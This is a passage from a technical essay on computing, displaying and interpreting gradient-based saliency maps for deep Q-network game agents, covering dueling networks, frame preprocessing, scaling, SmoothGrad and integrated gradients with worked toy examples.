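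A gap map can also be noisy, because it shows the difference between two gradients that may be large and nearly equal, so small errors in either can dominate the result. Wang and colleagues warn that when gaps are as small as those they measured in Seaquest, a little noise in the training updates can reorder the actions and make the agent's behaviour switch abruptly. A noisy gap map may therefore accurately reflect a very weak preference in the network, so it seems sensible to print the size of the gap next to the map.

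### Value and advantage in a dueling network

The architecture that Wang and colleagues introduced, the dueling network, appears to separate the two questions by design. After the convolutional layers it splits into two streams. One outputs a single number V(s), which is meant to estimate how good the state is. The other outputs a number A(s,a) for each action, which is meant to estimate the action's advantage, or how much better or worse it is than that baseline. A last step combines them, with n as the number of actions:

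Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ A(s,a′)

The network subtracts the mean because the plain sum V + A would leave the two parts undetermined. One could add a constant to V, subtract it from every A, and get the same Q-values. Since differentiation works term by term,

∇Q(s,a) = ∇V(s) + ∇A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ ∇A(s,a′)

If a dueling network computed the same Q-values as the three-pixel network, the gradient of V at s0 would be (4, 4, 0), and the gradient of the advantage of left minus the mean advantage would be (2, 0, 0). These would add up to (6, 4, 0), the gradient of Q(left).

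Averaging the formula for Q over all the actions cancels the advantage terms and leaves V(s). The V output is therefore the mean Q-value, whereas a state's value for a greedy agent is the highest Q-value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that V is "off-target by a constant". The offset is the same for every action, but it varies between states and so has its own gradient, which is (2, 0, 0) in the example. Wang and colleagues also considered subtracting the largest advantage instead of the mean, which would make V equal to the highest Q-value, but they chose the mean because it made training more stable.

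A mean over actions also depends on which actions are included. If the three-pixel network had a third action with the same Q-value as right, the agent would play the same way, but the gradient of the mean would change from (4, 4, 0) to about (3.3, 4, 0). Pixel x2 would then outrank x1 on the value map, although the gap between left and right would not change.

The A outputs have a worse problem. Subtracting the mean determines V, but adding the same amount to every A output still leaves Q unchanged. Suppose the raw outputs have the gradients (2, 7, 0) for left and (−2, 7, 0) for right. Their mean is (0, 7, 0), and subtracting it from the gradient for left gives (2, 0, 0), as before. A map of the raw output for left would show x2 as by far the brightest pixel, even though x2 doesn't affect any Q-value through the advantage stream. Training doesn't directly remove this common part, because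 the loss depends only on Q.

The safe way to compute an advantage map is to differentiate A(s,a) minus the mean of the A outputs. This difference equals Q(s,a) minus the mean Q-value, so an ordinary DQN can also produce value and advantage maps, without a dueling network. Wang and colleagues' formula for their advantage map takes the absolute gradient of the advantage output for the best action and doesn't mention subtracting the mean. If they applied it to the raw advantage stream, their map may include a part that has no effect on the agent.

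### The Enduro maps

Wang and colleagues published value and advantage maps for two moments in Enduro, a game in which the player overtakes other cars. The value map highlights the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map is mostly dark when no car is close ahead, and highlights the car when one is immediately in front. They explain that steering hardly matters on an empty road, while the cars on the horizon already affect future reward.

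This is plausible and illustrates the difference between the two questions well, but it rests on two frames from a 2015 paper. The caption's general claim is that the advantage stream has learned to attend only when cars are immediately in front. The paper doesn't test this by moving or removing a car, or by counting how often the pattern occurs. How dark a map looks also depends on its scaling.

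The figure is also easy to misread. *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (Nadali and Ebadzadeh, 2021) reprints it with a caption that says the advantage stream "gets high numeric values when a crash is imminent". The map shows the size of the gradient, which measures how much the advantage would change if the pixels changed, not how large the advantage is. For example, if the advantage were 3 whatever was on the screen, the map would be black.

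Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, drew similar pairs of maps for an A3C agent that plays the shooting game Doom. The agent has one output for the value of the state and a separate softmax output for the probabilities of its actions. The shift problem doesn't arise for those probabilities. In the shooting task the maps concentrate around the monster, and Sobh and Darwish take this as a sign of reasonable learning, again without a further test.

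### The argument that a map should be specific to the action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) use a chess position to argue against maps of Q(s,a). Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to b6 and traps black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it lowers the expected reward of every move, so a method that measures the change in Q(s,a) or in the state's value marks the queen as important. The paper calls the missing property specificity, meaning that a feature should count only if it affects the chosen action more than other actions.

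Their second requirement, relevance, excludes features that matter because they affect some other action. In the same position, removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive, but does not change the expected reward of the move to b6. Puri and colleagues want the pawn to be dark on the saliency map. This conflicts with naming an alternative action, since the pawn is a good explanation of why the bishop went to b6 rather than b4. Whether to show the pawn depends on whether the viewer is asking for that comparison.

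SARFA alters one feature at a time and measures Δp, the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen action, and K, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the relative standing of the other actions changes. The feature's saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

SARFA's behaviour for very small changes shows how much of the argument applies to gradient methods, although SARFA is not one itself. Δp becomes proportional to the softmax gradient, so specificity has a direct counterpart in gradient maps. K stays at 1 to first order because it depends on a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is at its minimum when nothing has changed. The relevance requirement therefore disappears, and a gradient map of the softmax or the gap would still highlight the pawn if a slight change to it altered the value of the move to b4.

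To test the maps, Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps from an earlier method that blurs parts of the input, and 25% with maps from the method of Iyer and colleagues. Puri and colleagues describe the last result as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. On another 100 puzzles, SARFA also agreed best with three strong players about which pieces mattered, and combining Δp and K worked better than using either alone.

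This is decent evidence that a map which mixes the general value of a position with the reasons for a move can mislead people. It is weaker evidence about what an agent uses, since both tests compare maps with human chess knowledge. The chess results come from Stockfish, which searches through future moves, and the Atari examples come from A3C agents, so for a DQN the case for specificity rests mainly on the algebra of a shared component.

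### Agents that predict a distribution of returns

Some later relatives of the DQN predict a distribution of returns (discounted future rewards) for each action. In one common design, the network gives each return v_i on a fixed list a probability p_i(s,a), and the Q-value is the average:

Q(s,a) = Σ v_i p_i(s,a), so ∇Q(s,a) = Σ v_i ∇p_i(s,a)

If the agent chooses the action with the highest average return, everything above about Q-values and gaps still applies. But a pixel can affect the predicted distribution of returns without affecting its average. Suppose the possible returns are 0, 10 and 20, and brightening a pixel changes their probabilities at rates of 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The derivative of the Q-value is 0 × 0.5 − 10 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 0, so the pixel is black on the usual map, even though brightening it makes returns of 0 and 20 more likely. Differentiating the probability of the lowest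 returns would better show which pixels affect the risk of a bad outcome.

*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes a similar agent, whose network outputs a softmax distribution over possible Q-values for each action. The paper's visualisations start from a chosen action and a chosen Q-value, but its saliency maps, which are made by blurring, measure the change in Q(s,a).

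The raw scores behind such a distribution are a poor choice of output to differentiate, for the same reason as in a classifier. Adding the same function of the frames to all of one action's scores changes the gradients of those scores but doesn't change the distribution or the Q-value.

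## Computing and displaying the map for a game frame

With an output chosen, computing its gradient takes one run of the network forwards and one backwards. Turning the 28,224 derivatives into a picture takes several more decisions, and each of them can change what a viewer sees. In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
x = frame stack as the network received it     # 4 × 84 × 84
freeze the weights; treat x as the variable
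q = network(x)                                 # one Q-value per action
y = q[a]                                       # or q[a] − q[b] for a gap
g = derivative of y with respect to x          # 4 × 84 × 84, signed
save x, q, a and g
m = reduce(|g|)                                # four frames to one
m = m / scale                                  # brightness
picture = overlay(enlarge(m), frame)
```

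### From the frame stack to the signed gradient

The array x should be the one from which the network chose its action, because rebuilding it from a screen recording could change the crop or the order of frames. The stack isn't full yet in the first few steps of a game. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, note that a DQN fills the gaps with frames of zeros, so an early map includes derivatives for frames that never appeared on the screen. They also found that their networks predicted the wrong values for these early states.

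The map should be computed with the weights of the network that selects the actions, not those of the older copy that supplies the training targets. Some later DQNs explore by adding random noise to the weights of their last layers, including the agent that *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) builds on. Unless this noise is turned off or held fixed, two runs on the same frames give different maps.

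The backward pass must start from a single number. If the code passes in the whole list of Q-values, the TensorFlow library returns the gradient of their sum without a warning. For the three-pixel network, that would be (8, 8, 0) instead of (6, 4, 0), the gradient for left. Helmboldt (2022) avoids this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* by setting every output except the greedy action's to zero before differentiating.

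Recording the action sent to the game is also useful, because it may not be the greedy one. The agent may have been exploring, or the surrounding code may have overridden its choice. In Helmboldt's Breakout set-up, for example, the code sends "fire" after a lost ball, because the game needs that action to release a new one.

Saving g with its signs takes about 113 kilobytes per map at four bytes per number. Every later step discards information, so saving g lets anyone who has it redo those steps differently. A quick test of the code is to raise one pixel slightly, run the network again and compare the change in the Q-value with the derivative. If the two disagree for nearly every pixel tried, the code probably differentiated the wrong output or used the wrong pixel scale.

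### What it costs

When the weights are frozen, a backward pass needs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so computing a map takes about as much as running the network twice. Separate maps for 18 actions take one forward pass and 18 backward passes. A gap map takes only one backward pass, because the code can subtract the two Q-values first. The maps that Simonyan and colleagues published took more computation, because each is an average over ten cropped and mirrored copies of a photograph. This averaging doesn't suit most games, since mirroring a frame swaps left and right.

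A perturbation map takes many more runs of the network, because each run tests a change to only one part of the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reduces the work by scoring only every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarging the result, but an 84 by 84 image still requires 17 × 17 = 289 altered inputs. Yang and colleagues also say that the method takes hundreds of forward passes per frame.

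Helmboldt timed several methods on the same Breakout agent. For each frame stack, the plain gradient needed one pass through the network, a version that averages over noisy copies needed 50, and RISE, which hides random parts of the input, needed 8,000. The gradient methods were about 30 times faster than the perturbation methods and took less than 1/24 of a second per map. The difference in time is much smaller than the difference in passes, probably because a graphics card can process many altered inputs at once. Huber and colleagues had to limit their perturbation methods to settings that took at most three seconds per map.

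The difference in speed is unnoticeable for a single frame, but it matters to someone computing maps for every step of many games or watching the map while the agent plays. Perturbation methods have the advantage of needing only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas computing a gradient requires access to the weights.

### Pixel units, grey conversion and resizing

The derivatives refer to the pixels of x, and these differ from the pixels on the screen in scale, colour and position.

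Helmboldt, like many others, scales grey levels from 0–255 to 0–1. A derivative of 5.1 per unit on that scale is 5.1 / 255 = 0.02 per grey level, so brightening the pixel by ten grey levels should raise the Q-value by about 0.2. Some programs divide by 255 before the network and others inside it, so the derivative for the same agent and pixel can be either 5.1 or 0.02.

Grey conversion usually computes 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the derivative for the grey pixel is 5.1, the derivatives for red, green and blue are 1.5, 3.0 and 0.6. Their ratio is always the same, so the map contains no information about colour beyond the grey value. Full red and half-bright green both become about grey level 76, so the network can't distinguish them. Laying the map over the original colour frame looks nicer, but it encourages explanations such as "the agent noticed the red ghost", even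 though the network received only grey values.

A saliency map can only cover the pixels left after cropping. Helmboldt's program cuts the top 50 rows off a frame 160 pixels wide and 210 high, which removes the score and the space above the bricks. He writes that this strip contains no useful information. But Zahavy and colleagues published maps from several games in which the score pixels are salient, and they argue that DQNs base their estimates partly on them. A map from Helmboldt's agent can't show whether this is true for Breakout, because its network doesn't receive the score pixels.

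The crop also has to be undone when the map is overlaid on the screen. Stretching Helmboldt's 84 by 84 map over all 210 rows would put a highlight from the middle of the map at row 105 instead of row 130, which is far enough to move it off a small object and onto whatever lies above.

His program then shrinks the remaining 160 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84 with nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies one screen pixel for each small pixel. Only 7,056 of the 25,600 screen pixels reach the network, so the other 72% have a derivative of zero for that frame, although the enlarged map colours them too. If the program averaged neighbouring pixels instead, each small pixel would draw on about 3.6 screen pixels, and a derivative of 5.1 would correspond to about 1.4 for each of them. With either method, details finer than one small pixel don't come from the gradient. Square blocks show the gradient more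 accurately than smooth enlargement, which adds values between the pixels and can turn a single noisy derivative into a soft blob that looks like an object.

Many pipelines also take the brighter value of each pixel over consecutive screen images, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as an optional step to reduce flicker. A moving object can then appear twice in a processed frame, or appear there but not in the latest screenshot. The processed frame is therefore the safest background for a map.

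### Four frames into one image

The gradient has four layers, one per frame, but most published pictures show only one. Simonyan and colleagues had a similar problem with colour photographs and took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel. Applying this rule to a DQN treats the frames as channels, but unlike colour channels, the frames show different moments.

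Three invented pixels show how far the possible rules differ. The derivatives run from the oldest frame to the newest.

| Pixel | Derivatives | Signed sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size | Size in newest frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, motion detector | 0, 0, −3, +3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B, steady brightness | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C, oldest frame only | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

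Pixel A is black under the signed sum, tied for brightest under the sum of sizes, and second under the largest size. Each column is valid but measures a different effect. The signed sum is the rate at which the Q-value changes if the pixel brightens in all four frames, as it would for a new object that stays still. It is zero for a motion detector. The largest size is the strongest effect of changing the pixel in a single frame. The sum of sizes is the largest possible effect of changing the pixel by the same amount in every frame, where each change can be either a brightening or a darkening. The combination of changes that produces this effect rarely occurs in a game.

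Helmboldt sums the absolute values of the gradient and attributes this method to Simonyan and colleagues, who took the maximum instead. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "vanilla gradient" which rule was used to make a map. Wang and colleagues say that they took the absolute gradient with respect to all the input frames and which colour channel they drew it in, but not whether or how they combined the frames.

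Yang and colleagues show only the newest frame, again as absolute values. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, also show only the newest frame but keep the signs, with green for positive and red for negative. They chose a single frame because averaging all four frames would make positive and negative gradients cancel. Showing only the newest frame makes the map easy to interpret, since every highlight lies on something visible at that moment, but it leaves out pixel C.

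For a single summary image, the largest absolute derivative across the stacked frames seems the best default, because derivatives of opposite sign can't cancel and the value has a simple meaning. However, it can mislead when overlaid on the newest frame. In Breakout, a large derivative in the oldest frame may fall on the ball's position at that time, which is empty in the newest frame. The viewer sees a highlight on bare background and may attribute it to noise, or to the agent anticipating where the ball will go.

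It helps to draw the four layers of the map separately, each over its own frame and with its signs. Rosynski and colleagues did this for a dueling DQN in Breakout and found positive values at the ball's old position in each of the three older frames, and strongly negative values around its current position. One would expect this pattern from a network that compares frames to detect motion. They used guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, so the numbers aren't derivatives of a Q-value and the signs may differ in a plain gradient map. Viewing the layers separately also helps to find bugs. If two frames are swapped or duplicated, highlights that should follow the ball will be in the wrong place. Rosynski and colleagues found an error in their own frame stacking from their visualisations.

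### Brightness

Screen brightness ranges from 0 to 1, so the derivatives have to be scaled, usually by dividing them by the largest value in the same map. This makes the brightest pixel equally bright in every map. If the largest derivative is 6 in one frame and 0.06 in the next, both maps peak at full white, although the same small change to the pixel with the largest derivative would change the Q-value a hundred times as much in the first frame. A viewer can't tell from these maps that the Q-value hardly depends on any single pixel in the second frame.

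Rosynski and colleagues compared scaling each frame separately with dividing all frames of a video by the same number. Separate scaling made the highlights flash, while a common scale gave smoother transitions. They also found the common scale best for comparing the value and advantage streams of a dueling network. Maps scaled separately can show where each stream is sensitive, but not which stream is more sensitive.

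A common scale can make some frames very dim. If the largest derivative in a long game is 60, a frame that peaks at 6 never gets brighter than a tenth of the range. A reasonable compromise is to divide by the 99th percentile of all the derivatives and let the larger ones saturate, provided the caption includes this detail. Printing each frame's largest derivative under its map is even simpler and works with any scale.

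Signed maps need a scale that is symmetric about zero. If a program rescales values from −3 to +1 to the range from 0 to 1, a derivative of zero becomes 0.75, and every irrelevant pixel appears light grey.

Some saliency maps ignore the size of the derivative. Yang and colleagues compare a soft mask, scaled from 0 to 1, with a binary mask that marks every pixel whose derivative isn't zero, and they prefer the binary mask because it is easier to look at. They differentiate the highest score in an attention layer, which scores each of 49 screen regions, rather than a Q-value. Given the sizes of their three convolutional layers, each score depends on a patch of at most 36 by 36 pixels, so their mask mostly outlines a fixed-size square around the top-scoring region. A Q-value depends on every region, so the same rule would mark most of the screen and give the viewer almost no information.

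### Laying the map over the frame

Wang and colleagues put the grey frame in the green and blue channels of a colour image and the saliency map in the red channel. A car with brightness 0.8 and no saliency then has the channel values (0, 0.8, 0.8) and looks strongly cyan. If its saliency is also 0.8, all three channels are equal and the car looks grey. Red appears only where the saliency exceeds the brightness of the frame, so the same derivative is much more conspicuous on a dark road than on a white car.

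The alternatives have similar side effects. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* adds the map to one colour channel of the original frame, where pixels that are already bright can change little. Yang and colleagues multiply the frame by the mask, which leaves black pixels black however large their derivatives are. Rosynski and colleagues lay the original frame over the gradients at 50% opacity, so the frame's brightness affects how strong a highlight looks. Since every overlay mixes the two images, it seems best to print the map on its own beside the overlay and use the overlay only to see where things are.

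### Choosing which frames to show

A trained agent can produce thousands of saliency maps per game, and an author who picks three by eye will tend to pick those that highlight sensible objects. Zahavy and colleagues used an early, less arbitrary way to choose. They ran a trained DQN and, for each of 120,000 states, recorded the game frame, the gradient and the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions, then used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to show each state as a point on a plot.

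Their program coloured the points by features such as the predicted value or the remaining oxygen in Seaquest. Clicking a point displayed its frame with the saliency map, and two buttons moved forwards and backwards through the game. A viewer could see what kind of situation a map came from and check whether neighbouring states gave similar maps. Neighbouring maps may differ because the gradient depends on which units are on in the lower layers, even when two states have the same activations in the last hidden layer and therefore the same Q-values.

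Zahavy and colleagues' examples from Seaquest show why several maps of similar situations are better than one. In each of three states, the agent could rescue a diver. The first map highlighted the diver while the agent shot at it, the second highlighted both the diver and an enemy, and the third didn't highlight the diver at all. Each map alone would have suggested a different conclusion about whether the agent notices divers. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent sometimes treats a diver as an enemy. Their evidence is mainly the shooting, because the map shows only that the diver's pixels affected the output.

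The display reduced the arbitrariness, but people still chose which points to click and which maps to print. Huber and colleagues let an algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, pick their example state, explicitly to prevent cherry-picking. It selects a varied set of states meant to give an overview of an agent's behaviour. They also tested how closely rankings of 28 settings of a perturbation method based on sets of ten such states matched the ranking based on 1,000 Pac-Man states. The selected states did well only when the algorithm had to make them very different from one another, and otherwise did worse than random ones. For most purposes, a random sample drawn before anyone has looked at the maps is probably good enough and is much easier to describe.

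### What a published map should state

Zahavy and colleagues describe their maps as the Jacobian of the network, without saying which row, and leave it to a figure caption to say that the gradients are those of the value. Small omissions of this kind are common, and they make a map hard to reproduce. A reader who wants to make the same picture needs to know:

- the network's layers, the saved weights and the rewards used in training, including any clipping
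- the exact frame stack, or the game version, random seed and step number that lead to it
- the preprocessing, in order: flicker removal, grey conversion, crop, resizing method, pixel range and order of the frames
- the output differentiated, with the action or actions named, their Q-values, and the action the game received
- whether the backward pass was a plain gradient or a modified one, and how the maker handled any noise in the weights or averaging over copies
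- the rule for reducing four frames to one, and whether it kept the signs
- the number that corresponds to full brightness, its units, and whether it applies to one frame or to many
- the enlargement method, the frame underneath and the way the two were blended
- how many maps the author made, and how the author chose the ones shown
- where to find the signed gradient and the code

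## Where the linear approximation stops holding, and what can replace it

Predictions from the gradient can be badly wrong for large changes to the input. In the three-pixel network, setting x1 to 0 lowers Q(left) by 1.2, but the gradient of 6 predicts a fall of 3.0. Raising x3 from 0.2 to 1 lowers Q(left) by 1.0, to 2.2. Q(right) stays at 2.9, so the agent goes right instead of left, even though the gradient for x3 is 0 and that pixel is black on the map. Both errors occur because a ReLU switches on or off between the old state and the new one.

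### Activation regions

For any given frame stack, each ReLU in the network is either on or off. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this down as a string of ones and zeros, one per unit, and call it the activation pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Within the region no ReLU switches, so the whole network reduces to one linear function:

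Q(s,a) = W_r s + b_r

Here r is the region, and W_r is the product of all the layers' weight matrices after every weight leading out of an inactive unit is set to zero. W_r is the input gradient, so the gradient is the same everywhere in the region. Max-pooling adds boundaries between regions where a different position takes the largest value in its neighbourhood.

The three-pixel network has three ReLUs and eight regions. At s0 the pattern is 110, and when x1 falls below 0.3 it becomes 010 and the gradient changes from (6, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0). On the way from 0.5 to 0, x1 therefore covers the first 0.2 at a slope of 6, which lowers Q(left) by 1.2, and the remaining 0.3 at a slope of 0. The linear approximation applies the slope of 6 to the whole distance. For a change from s0 to any other state s1, the exact result is

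Q(s1,a) − Q(s0,a) = Σ_r f_r w_rᵀ(s1 − s0)

where f_r is the fraction of the straight line between the two states that lies in region r, and w_r is the gradient there. The error of the linear approximation therefore depends on how much of the line lies outside the region of s0 and on how much the gradients there differ from the one at s0.

Cohan and colleagues locate the edges exactly by going through the network layer by layer and splitting the line wherever a unit's input reaches zero. They applied this to control policies with 32 to 192 units, trained with the PPO algorithm. The number of edges per unit of distance was roughly proportional to the number of ReLUs, and training raised it by only about half along a fixed path. The 2013 DQN has 9,248 ReLUs (6,400 in the first layer, 2,592 in the second and 256 in the third), so its regions are probably much smaller. We can't estimate how much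 smaller from these results, because the policies weren't Q-networks and didn't read game frames.

A simpler check for a particular change is to apply 10%, 50% and 100% of it and compare each result with the gradient's prediction. For a change that takes x1 to 0, the prediction is right at 10% (−0.3), slightly off at 50% (−1.5 against an actual −1.2) and badly off at 100%.

### What training does not fix

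The DQN loss, as Li and colleagues write it, has no term for the input gradient, so training affects the gradient only indirectly, by fitting the Q-values of nearby states.

Suppose x3 equals 0.2 in every state the agent visits. Adding 50(x3 − 0.2) to Q(left) then changes no Q-value in any of those states, so the loss and the agent's play stay the same. But the gradient becomes (6, 4, 50), and the saliency map peaks at a pixel that never changes. A real DQN is more constrained, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights all over the screen, but the layer after the convolutions has separate weights for each position. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) write in *SmoothGrad* that typical training of image classifiers likewise gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly.

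Several alternatives to the plain gradient are also limited, because they run the network on altered frames and training doesn't directly fit Q-values to frames that the game never produces.

### Abrupt changes in the gradient

Plain gradient maps of game-playing agents are often speckled. Rosynski and colleagues found noise mixed with the important features in both games they studied, and considered the method poorly suited to debugging. One likely cause is that the gradient changes sharply with tiny changes in the input. Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see. The classifier still labeled it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

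Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) explain this in terms of frequency in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Differentiation multiplies each wave in a function by its frequency, so it exaggerates fine ripples. Suppose the Q-value has a sine-wave ripple that moves it only 0.01 above and below its average and repeats every time a pixel brightens by 0.01. The ripple's steepest slope is 2π × 0.01 / 0.01, or about 6.3, which is more than the derivative of x1. A ReLU network contains no sine waves, but many small kinks close together can have a similar effect.

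SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad(s) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇Q(s + ε_k, a)

Each entry of ε_k comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the three-pixel network with σ = 0.1, the edge at x1 = 0.3 lies two standard deviations below the current value of 0.5. The first unit is therefore on in 97.7% of the copies, and the average derivative for x1 is 0.977 × 6 = 5.86. The edge for x3 is seven standard deviations away, so the average derivative for x3 stays at 0.

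| σ | x1 | x2 | x3 | Average Q(left) over the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | 5.86 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.93 | 3.37 | −0.81 | 3.87 |

The last column matters because, with enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient map of the Q-value averaged over noisy frames. At σ = 0.5 this average is 3.87 at s0, whereas the agent's own Q-value is 3.2. The forward passes already compute the noisy Q-values, so printing their average and counting how often the noise changes the greedy action needs no extra passes. If the average differs much from the original Q-value, or the greedy action changes often, the map describes a function that the agent isn't using. The relation also requires averaging the signed gradients before taking the absolute value, because otherwise fluctuations of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling.

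With σ at 0.5, SmoothGrad does pick up x3. But the third unit is on only in noisy copies where x3 exceeds 0.9, and in about two thirds of those x3 exceeds 1, which is brighter than white. So most of the evidence for x3 comes from inputs that can't occur.

Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses 20 copies and a σ of 0.1, applied to an inner layer of the agent's network. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, a result that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites from earlier work. For x1 at σ = 0.1, the typical error with 50 copies is about 0.13.

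If the DQN takes pixel values from 0 to 255, noise with a σ of 0.1 has a standard deviation of only a tenth of a grey level and may smooth the map very little. Independent noise in each of the four stacked frames looks like flicker, so it activates any filter that detects motion. Adding the same noise to all four frames avoids the flicker, but then the noisy copies include only changes that last for the whole stack.

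The noise level σ also affects which pixels stand out. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that noise suppresses high frequencies while the gradient amplifies them, so each σ selects a band of frequencies. They prove that SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that averages squared gradients, can rank two pixels in opposite orders at different noise levels. They propose either computing a suitable σ from the network or combining maps made with several values of σ. A simpler precaution is to draw the map at two or three noise levels and trust only what appears in every map.

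It isn't settled whether the speckle should be removed. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its maps, still describes the question as uncertain. The unsmoothed gradient is the right one for studying how a tiny change to the input could mislead the agent.

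### Flat regions

Averaging over a small neighbourhood doesn't help when the function is flat throughout it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-ReLU example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. A DQN can behave the same way if it already responds fully to an enemy of ordinary brightness. Brightening the enemy then adds nothing to the response, so the enemy is dark on the saliency map.

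Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, requires a baseline s′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the map should explain. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the current input and multiplies the result by the change in the pixel:

IG_i(s) = (s_i − s′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂Q(s′ + t(s − s′), a)/∂s_i dt

With a black image as the baseline for the three-pixel network, every pixel rises in proportion from 0 to its current value along the line. The first unit switches on when x1 passes 0.3, 60% of the way along, so the average derivative with respect to x1 is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and its integrated gradient is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. The second unit switches on 37.5% of the way along, which gives x2 an average derivative of 2.5 and an integrated gradient of 2.0. The third unit stays off, so x3 has an integrated gradient of 0.

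The three numbers add up to 3.2, the Q-value at s0 minus the Q-value of the black image, which is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It also provides a check on the calculation, because in practice programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. With only ten evenly spaced points (at 5%, 15% and so on), x2 comes out at 1.92 and the total at 3.12 instead of 3.2, a sign that more points are needed.

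The method also works on differences between outputs. For Q(right), the integrated gradients are 0.4, 2.0 and 0. Subtracting these from the values for Q(left) gives 0.8, 0 and 0 for the action gap. Q(right) is higher by 0.5 on a black image, and Q(left) is higher by 0.3 at s0, so the gap changes by 0.8, all of it attributed to x1.

Integrated gradients still misses x3. The method can detect a flat region only if the function changes between the baseline and the current input, and Q(left) doesn't change as x3 goes from 0 to 0.2. What matters lies on the other side, above 0.9. A white baseline reaches it:

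| Baseline | Q(left) at the baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| White | 6.0 | −3.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −2.8 |

Now x3 gets 1.0, because Q(left) is higher with x3 dark than with it white. But x1 changes from positive to negative, because making it grey instead of white lowers Q(left). Both rows are correct, but they compare s0 with different baselines, so readers can't interpret the map if the caption gives only the method's name.

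Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, which for an image classifier can be a black image. This advice doesn't work as well for Q-values. A near-zero class probability means that the network detects no sign of the class, but a Q-value of zero can mean that the agent predicts no more reward, as in a lost game. A black frame stack may also have any Q-value. The most similar input in training is the partly empty stack at the start of a game, and Zahavy and colleagues found that the predictions for it were wrong.

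An average frame is no safer than a black one as the baseline for integrated gradients. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which evaluates attribution methods on models of physical systems, warns that a mean state may never occur, and that even a path between two realistic states can pass through meaningless ones. In Breakout, the average frame would show the ball as a faint haze over much of the screen, and a straight path from black would show every object fading in together. The game produces neither, so integrated gradients uses derivatives at inputs where training did least to determine them.

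*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys several recent methods that change the integration path. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with small derivatives first, to avoid noisy stretches of the path. Blur Integrated Gradients gradually sharpens a blurred image, and a third group of methods keeps to images that are plausible under a generative model. The third approach seems the most relevant to games, but it requires a good generative model of the frames, and any error in that model becomes an error in the map. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead addresses the dependence on a single baseline and the noise that builds up along a single path.

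Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, so it doesn't show that a map is correct. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a general formula that divides each small change in the output among the pixels according to a set of weights. A method called IDGI uses weights proportional to the squared derivatives. On the path from black to s0, this gives 1.72 for x1 and 1.48 for x2, instead of 1.2 and 2.0. Both pairs add up to 3.2, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders.

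Sundararajan and colleagues also defended their choice by arguing that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a list of reasonable axioms, one of which requires that pixels with equal roles be treated equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. Sarpong and Commey consider this a stronger case for the method but point out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also don't establish which baseline suits Breakout.

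### Layer-wise relevance propagation

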